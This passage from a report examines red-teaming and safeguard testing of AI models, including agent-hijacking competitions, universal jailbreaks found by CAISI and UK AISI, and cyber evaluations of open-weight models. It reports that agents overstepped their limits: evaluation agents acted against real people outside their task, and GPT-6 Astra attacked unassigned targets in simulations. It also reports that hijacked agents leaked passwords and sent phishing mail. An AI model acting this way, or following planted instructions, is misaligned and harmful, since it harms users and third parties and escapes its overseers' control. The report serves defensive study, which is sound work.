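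Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. Dziemian (2026) infers from this, in the Gray Swan summary *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that more effort always produced more successes. That is true of the count, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who had found one good attack could keep adding to the total by rewording it, without finding a new weakness.

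Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern, because it mostly reflects how hard it is to find an attack that works. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker could search for a working attack privately, on their own account, and send only that attack to victims. Dziemian also argues that the rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. This is a weaker reason, because the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack, and almost all emails do not.

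### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker may be able to develop an attack on one model and use it against another. To test how well attacks transfer, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, against all 13 models and two others.

Attacks transferred mainly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on all the other models. The 276 sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

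Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, which other models share, while attacks on weaker models can rely on simpler tricks that better training already prevents. A participant could also have developed an attack on an easy model and refined it until it beat a hard one, so that it had already worked on the easy model before anyone tested transfer. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants could carry strategies from one model to another and that this may inflate the transfer rates. Forty-four attacks are also a small sample, perhaps from only a few people, but the difference between the two directions is far too large to be chance.

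Because of this asymmetry, everyone who uses a weaker model should worry about a new attack on the most robust one, but an attack on a weak model is much less of a threat to users of strong models. For this reason, Gray Swan released 95 attacks on the Qwen model that had not worked on any closed model and withheld the more dangerous ones.

The retest is less useful for judging newer models. The 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model had not been in the competition and nobody had developed any of the attacks against it, so for that model they were just another fixed test. Google may well have also made the model more robust.

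### Volunteers and state adversaries

The competition may not show what a hostile government could do. Participants competed for a share of $40,000, which comes to less than $5 per successful attack. A foreign intelligence service could employ specialists for months, gather information on a particular target and combine a hijacked agent with stolen passwords or ordinary hacking. The competition allowed only one piece of planted text and one turn by the agent.

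The objection doesn't weaken the successful attacks, but it matters for the 24 scenarios in which nobody beat Opus 4.5, because a well-funded team might have. Still, some of the amateurs were very good. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models.

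Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since the participants knew so much about each scenario. That is reasonable for attackers of similar skill who know less, but too strong for attackers in general. A capable team can add a lot, as CAISI showed when it raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on an unchanged model. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates, at least at the top, because Opus 4.5 also did best in the retest. Even so, a state that wanted to hijack a particular agent would put all its effort into that agent, and the agent's owner could infer little about the outcome from an average over 13 models.

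Recruiting able volunteers is also getting harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The Arena's community has about 15,000 members, and he thinks it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them. This complicates comparisons over time, because a fall in the success rate could mean that the models had improved or that the best attackers had left.

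### What happened to the data

UK AISI and CAISI received the full set of attacks, which lets them run the complete test without Gray Swan. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its security measurements and to advise on the design of later competitions. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, but not those on its rivals' closed models. Dziemian explains that companies can use the attacks they received to train defences, while the ones they don't have remain useful for testing. The public received the scenarios, the judging software and the 95 attacks on the Qwen model.

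Gray Swan also uses attacks from the Arena to train its automated attacker, which tested Beam, so volunteers' ideas can be used against models that no volunteer has attacked. Because the automated attacker was trained by attacking Claude models, Abdulhamid and colleagues advise caution in comparing its results across models.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may consist of the same attack repeated. The competition's data could have this problem, because 50 people produced most of it and reworded attacks counted as new. The retest's limit of nine attacks per model and scenario prevents the most prolific from dominating it, but those nine could still be variations on one idea.

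Abdulhamid and colleagues list five further rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched a larger one with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn reports that the money came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and that no government body was a sponsor. Abdulhamid and colleagues describe its targets as production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent in a finished product. The results should therefore be more informative about deployed systems than those from 2025. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, some of them on models without safeguards, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

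## Joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and what was fixed

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic showed CAISI and UK AISI how their safeguards worked, and fixed flaws while testing was still under way. The GAO's investigators and the competition's participants had to attack safeguards without seeing how they worked.

Most public information about these tests comes from the companies, so they decided which of their own flaws to describe. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) both appeared on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short notices that confirm the government bodies' part and refer readers to the companies' posts for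 details.

The tests were voluntary. When NIST announced agreements with both companies in 2024, it planned to work with Britain's institute to suggest safety improvements. CAISI's early work with OpenAI measured what models could do in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025, CAISI and OpenAI extended this work to the security of OpenAI's agents.

### What the testers could see

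Both companies gave testers far more access than customers get. OpenAI's entries in the table are about UK AISI's work on biological misuse, while Anthropic gave access to both institutes.

| Access | Provider | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic | Which weaknesses the company could repair before customers use the product |
| Models without guardrails | OpenAI, Anthropic | How much help the safeguards hold back, and whether a bypass releases all of it |
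| Internal policies on forbidden content | OpenAI, Anthropic | Whether an answer really breaks the company's rules |
| Output of safety monitors | OpenAI (the monitors' written reasoning), Anthropic (classifier scores) | How close a failed attack came to succeeding |
| Adjustable protection | OpenAI (chosen safeguards switched off), Anthropic (versions from unprotected to fully protected) | Which layer of protection stops an attack |
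| Design details and known flaws | OpenAI (design details), Anthropic (both) | Where to concentrate the search |

OpenAI also built custom versions of its system for UK AISI and adapted them as results came in.

The monitors' output saves testers a great deal of time. An outsider whose attack fails sees only a refusal, which looks the same whether the attack nearly worked or was hopeless. Similarly, guessing the combination of a four-digit lock takes about 5,000 tries on average if the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, but at most 40 if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit.

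Switching some safeguards off also lets testers find failures in the others faster. Suppose a product has three safeguards and each independently misses one attack in ten. Only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, so a tester facing the whole product could work for a long time without learning anything about any one of them. With two switched off, the tester needs about ten attacks to see the third fail.

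But testing the layers separately can't show whether they fail together. If all three safeguards missed the same attacks, one attack in ten would get through the whole system. Testers therefore also have to attack the system as a whole. OpenAI found this part of UK AISI's work especially useful because it exposed configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

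OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have these advantages, so the GAO's covert test is better evidence about outsiders.

### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The American tests of ChatGPT Agent led to the best-documented repair. The product, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, it can do multi-step research, operate a remote web browser, run code and connect to outside services such as Google Drive.

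CAISI's team included specialists in computer security and AI agent security. The team used early access to the product to learn how its parts fitted together, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws, both of a kind that occurs in ordinary software.

According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections in the product would stop anyone from exploiting them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers instead.

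CAISI later combined the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that another person's agent could reach during that session, and impersonated that person on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

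CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The speed mattered because the product already had customers.

A chain of steps cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, so the hijacking must have worked at least half the time. That is far above the 8.5% that participants in the Gray Swan competition achieved against the weakest model, but the competition's rate includes the failed tries on the way to a working attack. CAISI's 50% describes a finished attack, so it is more comparable to the 81% that government red teamers reached against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

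Either kind of specialist, working alone, might have missed the danger. A conventional security team might have recorded two flaws as unexploitable and given them a low priority. A team that tested only the model might have shown that it followed planted instructions without discovering how much of the user's session an attacker could then control.

OpenAI does not say in its account which part of the chain it repaired. The speed of the repair suggests that it fixed the conventional flaws, which are usually easier to fix than an agent's vulnerability to hijacking. That would have closed this route into the user's session without making the agent harder to hijack.

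### Biological safeguards at OpenAI

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers, some of them biosecurity specialists, looked for universal bypasses, which are single methods that work across a range of forbidden requests. A universal bypass is more serious than a single bad answer because an attacker who needs help with many steps can use it for all of them.

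The evidence of uplift in this field is better than what the GAO had for its scenarios. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a comparison between non-experts who wrote virology laboratory protocols using leading AI models and non-experts who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than that. If one person in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, the odds would have been 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 34%. Someone with a feasible protocol would still have to do the laboratory work.

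UK AISI worked with OpenAI in rounds, attacking a prototype and then attacking it again after OpenAI had strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its classifiers (programs that sort harmful content from harmless). OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal bypasses to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement.

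OpenAI has not published how many of the reports led to a completed fix, or how much its monitoring improved. It reports UK AISI's view that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. Late in the testing, finding a universal bypass took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect a malicious user who tried to develop one, and that the company would eventually ban that user.

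The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. UK AISI saw the flags, but OpenAI had switched off account bans so that the testers could continue. The exercise therefore could not show how quickly OpenAI would have banned them. In the GAO's test, the one company that suspended an investigator's account did so only after testing ended. An attacker might also spread the work over several accounts, or develop the bypass on another model and use the monitored product only at the end.

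Government testers were a small part of the effort. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns and also worked with other outside testers.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic asked CAISI and UK AISI to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that spots and blocks attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The two institutes tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, some before release and some after. At the busiest times, the teams were in contact every day.

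Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found but doesn't say how many problems they found in total. One was a weakness to planted instructions, which the company patched. Two were families of methods for disguising harmful requests, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering in response. Another was a sophisticated universal bypass that the normal detection missed. The company judged that a patch would have stopped only that one bypass, so it restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness.

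In the last example, the testers built an automated system that improved attacks step by step, and it turned a weak bypass into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

If the restructuring worked, it is the most valuable of these repairs, because an attacker can often get around a narrow patch by rewording the attack. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check. Anthropic published no figures on how often attacks succeeded before and after the change, and a new design can have weaknesses the old one lacked.

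Anthropic also pays members of the public to report bypasses. It says this programme produces many varied reports, while a specialist team that has worked with the system for a long time can find subtler flaws. On nuclear weapons, the government helped build the safeguard itself. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes how the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, to build a classifier that it now runs on real conversations. The agency contributed knowledge that no company could easily get elsewhere.

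### Why testers count hours

By late 2025 UK AISI had found universal bypasses in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Once bypassed, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Testers therefore could not distinguish the best-protected system from the worst, or tell whether a company's repairs had helped, just by checking whether a bypass existed.

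UK AISI's *Trends Report* compares how long an expert needed to bypass the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, the expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked on requests about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. UK AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

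A curious teenager has the patience for ten minutes of work, but a requirement of seven hours of expert work will put off most casual users and give the company more time to detect the attempt through its monitoring. A well-organised group could still easily spare a day.

The 40-fold figure is less precise than it looks. Suppose that an expert has the same small chance of finding a bypass in every minute of searching, regardless of how long the search has already lasted. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search lasts at least *r* times as long as the first is

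1 / (1 + *r*)

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes. With a single search of each system, the chance of luck producing a gap this large is 1/43, or about 2.3%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could easily be several times smaller or larger than 40-fold. A publicly known method was enough for the first system but not for the second, which is better evidence of progress.

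The number of hours measures how long it takes to find a bypass. Once someone publishes the seven-hour method, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it until the company fixes the flaw, so the figure can quickly become outdated. The figure also depends on how much the testers could see, since a person who can watch classifier scores will search faster than one who can't.

Automation makes expert hours an even less complete measure of how hard a system is to bypass. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. Such a search also takes computing and repeated attempts, which are not included in expert hours.

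UK AISI also warns that a model that answers a harmful request isn't necessarily dangerous, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A bypass that takes seven hours but produces accurate instructions could be worse than one that takes ten minutes and produces useless ones.

### Uneven protection

Progress on safeguards against biological misuse has not extended to all other harmful content. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), puts the time needed to bypass safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the 40-fold gap between the two systems in the *Trends Report*. A company could truthfully report great progress or very little, depending on which requests it counted.

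Companies often build extra monitoring for one kind of misuse and rely on the model's trained refusals for others. Some subjects are also easier to block because they have fewer innocent uses. Even within one subject, UK AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any bypass. The GAO's success with plans for bombs and attacks on the electrical grid fits this pattern, since neither scenario was about biology.

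The differences between companies are just as wide. UK AISI found that widely available methods still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributes these differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. It also reports that open-weight models are especially hard to protect.

UK AISI found little link between models' capability and their robustness to attacks from Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The link was also weak in the later competition to hijack agents.

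Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and computer security, has noticed similar differences between products. He told CyberScoop that the safeguards on commercial chatbots had become harder to bypass with each release, but that in his experience AI coding tools paid less attention to whether a task was malicious.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal bypass after six hours of expert work. The test covered safeguards against cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that protection had weakened since the year before, when a bypass took seven hours. Six hours compares well with the 10 minutes that Davies gives for subjects other than biology, but that figure covers a broad mixture of harmful content and a different set of models.

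The repair was less satisfactory than the one to ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it had dealt with the bypass and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber bypass. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test that final version. The exercise therefore lacked a proper retest after the fix, which is the main advantage of joint testing.

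CAISI did test a repair in June. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations and Claude Fable 5, built on the same model but with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a possibly harmful request about computer security, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users.

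Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass provided little extra capability, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic relayed this verdict without giving a success rate or the hours of work involved, which makes it much harder to interpret than UK AISI's finding on GPT-5.5.

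The episode led Anthropic to propose, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain the method

The hours experts need to find a bypass are mainly relevant to the last two. Those hours don't measure uplift, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. If weaker models offer the same help, a bypass matters little even if it takes five minutes to find. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1, a later version.

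OpenAI's own tests suggest that its models are becoming much harder to manipulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with that model in September, reports that resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker would need about 330 tries for an even chance of success, up from 18. The improvement may be smaller against people who use other kinds of attack, because OpenAI generated the test attacks with GPT-Red, the automated red-teamer whose methods it also uses in training its models.

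The company has also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. This addresses the weakness that the GAO's investigators exploited, because the model's refusals can now depend on who is asking as well as on the question.

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, but with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in wholly simulated exercises, the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models. These results are evidence of what the model attempts without those safeguards, but they don't measure how well the finished product would resist a malicious customer.

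The information and skills that the safeguards block are becoming more useful to attackers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat UK AISI's hardest simulated network for testing hacking ability. A six-hour bypass of such a model would be more useful to a criminal than a six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5, so safeguards have to improve to keep the risk from rising.

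Testing these abilities is also risky. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. The agents had been given internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Governments that ask for powerful models without guardrails take on some of the developer's responsibility for containing them.

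### Can invited testers be independent?

A tester who needs the developer's permission has reason to avoid offending it, because the developer can limit testing time, withhold the final version or decline to take part next time. Transformer used the case of GPT-5.5 to argue that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the repaired safeguards worked, and that a company should not make the final decision to release such a model. The developer had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

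Access can also depend on politics. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). It had reportedly dropped the request by October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

The main reason to accept these terms is that cooperative testing gets things fixed. CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent led to a fix within a business day, and UK AISI's work led OpenAI and Anthropic to change safeguards that many people rely on. The GAO was far more independent, but nobody outside the companies can link any fix to its test. An outsider also could not have tested a prototype, and UK AISI says the companies' non-public tools and details of their safeguards helped its evaluations.

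Testers' dependence on developers undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones. When CAISI demonstrates an attack that works half the time, OpenAI can reproduce it, and the attack works regardless of CAISI's relationship with the company. A finding that safeguards are strong depends on how hard the testers tried, how long they had and whether they saw the version that customers would use, and readers have to trust the testers on all of this.

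UK AISI has published alarming results, including that it bypassed every system it tested. But the *Trends Report* does not name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison. The institute says it wants to show general trends without ranking developers. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents customers from choosing the better-protected product and spares the worst performer embarrassment. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that before that report, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

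A legal right of access would remove the threat of exclusion and let testers insist on examining the final version. It might not secure the custom test versions and daily discussions with engineers that helped make the 2025 work productive, because these are harder to compel than the handover of a model and its documents. Companies still have a reason to provide them, because they want to find flaws before criminals do.

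Even without such a law, governments have some power over developers. The export controls on Fable 5 took a leading product off the market within days of its release. The controls were crude, though, and Amazon's researchers, rather than a government test, found the bypass that prompted them.

Anthropic's commitments after that episode would fill part of the gap that GPT-5.5 exposed. Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic staff. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant bypass, so that government testers can try to break them. These promises are voluntary too, and Anthropic wants Congress or regulators to make such rules binding equally on every leading developer.

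## Tests of models that anyone can download

Testers don't need permission to examine an open-weight model. They can attack their own copy for as long as they like, and the developer cannot withhold the final version from them. Criminals can do the same, and once the model is released, the developer has few ways left to stop them.

### What a developer gives up

The companies whose chatbots the GAO tested could suspend an account or change a filter because every request passed through their servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists the measures that depend on it: monitoring use, running classifiers, banning users, strengthening safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdrawing the model.

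Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after publication, since the tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights. But UK AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. If the developer publishes a safer version, people who prefer the old one will keep it.

A test of a published model therefore cannot lead to the kind of repair that CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent produced. It measures capabilities that adversaries already have. Defenders can use the result to decide how fast to prepare, and businesses to decide whether to build on the model.

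Hardware remains an obstacle to misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running the Beijing company's model on cloud servers with powerful data-centre chips. Few people own such machines, but many can rent them. A cloud company could refuse a suspicious customer, so it has some of the control that the developer has lost.

UK AISI acknowledges that open release also has benefits. A hospital could run a model without sending patients' data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and be sure that no supplier would change it. UK AISI's own researchers need open weights for some of their safety work.

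### DeepSeek against American models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the comparison used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

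CAISI tested agent hijacking in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked their users' passwords.

A twelvefold ratio is hard to interpret without the base rate. If the base rate were 0.5%, the rate at which people hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, 6% of attacks would succeed, but if it were 8%, 96% would.

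CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common bypass technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American models complied with 8%.

The hijacking result matters most to a business that builds an agent on DeepSeek's model, because the business would be the victim. The 94% compliance rate matters to a company that offers the model to the public as a chatbot. It is less informative about determined attackers, who could download R1-0528 and remove its refusals even if it had complied with only 8% of requests. CAISI made this point in 2026, when it described its bypass tests of open-weight models as giving a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

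A model's capabilities matter more when an attacker has downloaded it. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.

### Newer Chinese models

CAISI later tested several other Chinese models. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but in CAISI's tests it solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

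GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none ever worked. An automated attacker that adapted to each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for willingness and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

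In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while the company still controlled access to it. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A test of an open-weight model can affect whether the public gets it only before the weights are released. The institutes found that the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to develop attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

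The institutes also measured how far Kimi K3 could get through The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

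One success in ten runs gives a rough estimate of a model's chances, but an attacker can run the model again. If each run has a 10% chance of success, nine independent runs have a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as one of the best closed models has in a single run. In a real network, though, eight failed intrusions might well alert somebody. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is more like a small, badly protected business than a bank.

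Repetition would help less where the model lacks the skill altogether. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 of them on average.

### The charge of protectionism

The 2025 evaluation appeared with a statement from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump had directed CAISI, in his AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation industrial policy presented as security research. Hartford has an interest in the reputation of open models, as a maker of uncensored ones, but the objections deserve an answer on their merits.

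CAISI found no spyware or backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, and a model running on its owner's machine sends no data to China. This is a good reason to distinguish the downloaded model from DeepSeek's app. The hijacking result still matters, however, because an agent needs access to email or the web to be useful, and an outsider who hijacks it can make it send data out even if the model runs locally.

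Hartford also objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and so may have blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models share. The comparison did include the open-weight gpt-oss, but one model is too few to establish what is normal for open models. In Gray Swan's competition, participants hijacked the open-weight Kimi K2 only slightly more than half as often as Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so openness alone is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's weakness.

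The complaint about private benchmarks is harder to settle. Outsiders cannot check these benchmarks, but publishing them would let developers prepare for them. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's set, which included tasks that developers had not seen. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results.

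The same evaluation, from 2026, found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. An agency trying to promote American models would probably have left out V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The British government's involvement in the Kimi K3 assessment also makes it harder to attribute the results to American trade policy.

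These tests also serve a political purpose. In a June 2026 letter to White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) defended publication as a way to help businesses avoid insecure models, and also praised CAISI for its part in the contest with China. A test can serve both purposes and still be accurate, but they affect which products the public hears about. CAISI has published detailed accounts of Chinese models' weaknesses, while most of what is known about its work on ChatGPT Agent and Claude came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer can reasonably trust CAISI's measurements and ignore the commerce secretary's summary of them.

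### Measuring the lag

UK AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The simplest way to estimate such a lag is to give an open model a set of tasks, find the leading closed model with the most similar score, and count the months between their release dates. UK AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could do to others that require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months.

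CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI then plots ability against release date and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the Chinese and American models.

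A single ability score can hide large differences between subjects. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but it solved 32% of the problems in CAISI's hacking benchmark and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The estimates for two models show how the lag changes with the test:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
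| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates how far DeepSeek trails the best closed models. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of those tests, but they resemble a real intrusion more closely than the short tasks do. However, UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have underestimated them.

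The lag matters because it gives defenders time. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model could do the same between May and August. With the 2025 lag, it would have been between July and November. Until then, companies can use the closed model to find and repair their own flaws before attackers get the same ability from an open model, which they can run without an account that a provider could suspend.

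This assumes that the next lag will be similar to the last one. UK AISI cautions against this assumption for the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If the lag were similar, open models would catch up with those two between August and November. Kimi K3 was still well short of them in July, but that was only three months after the jump.

Open models can also be far cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could therefore run V4 Pro 71 times, so a low success rate offers less protection. The extra attempts don't make V4 Pro as good as Opus, because some models stall at the same step however often they try.

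### Models without their safety training

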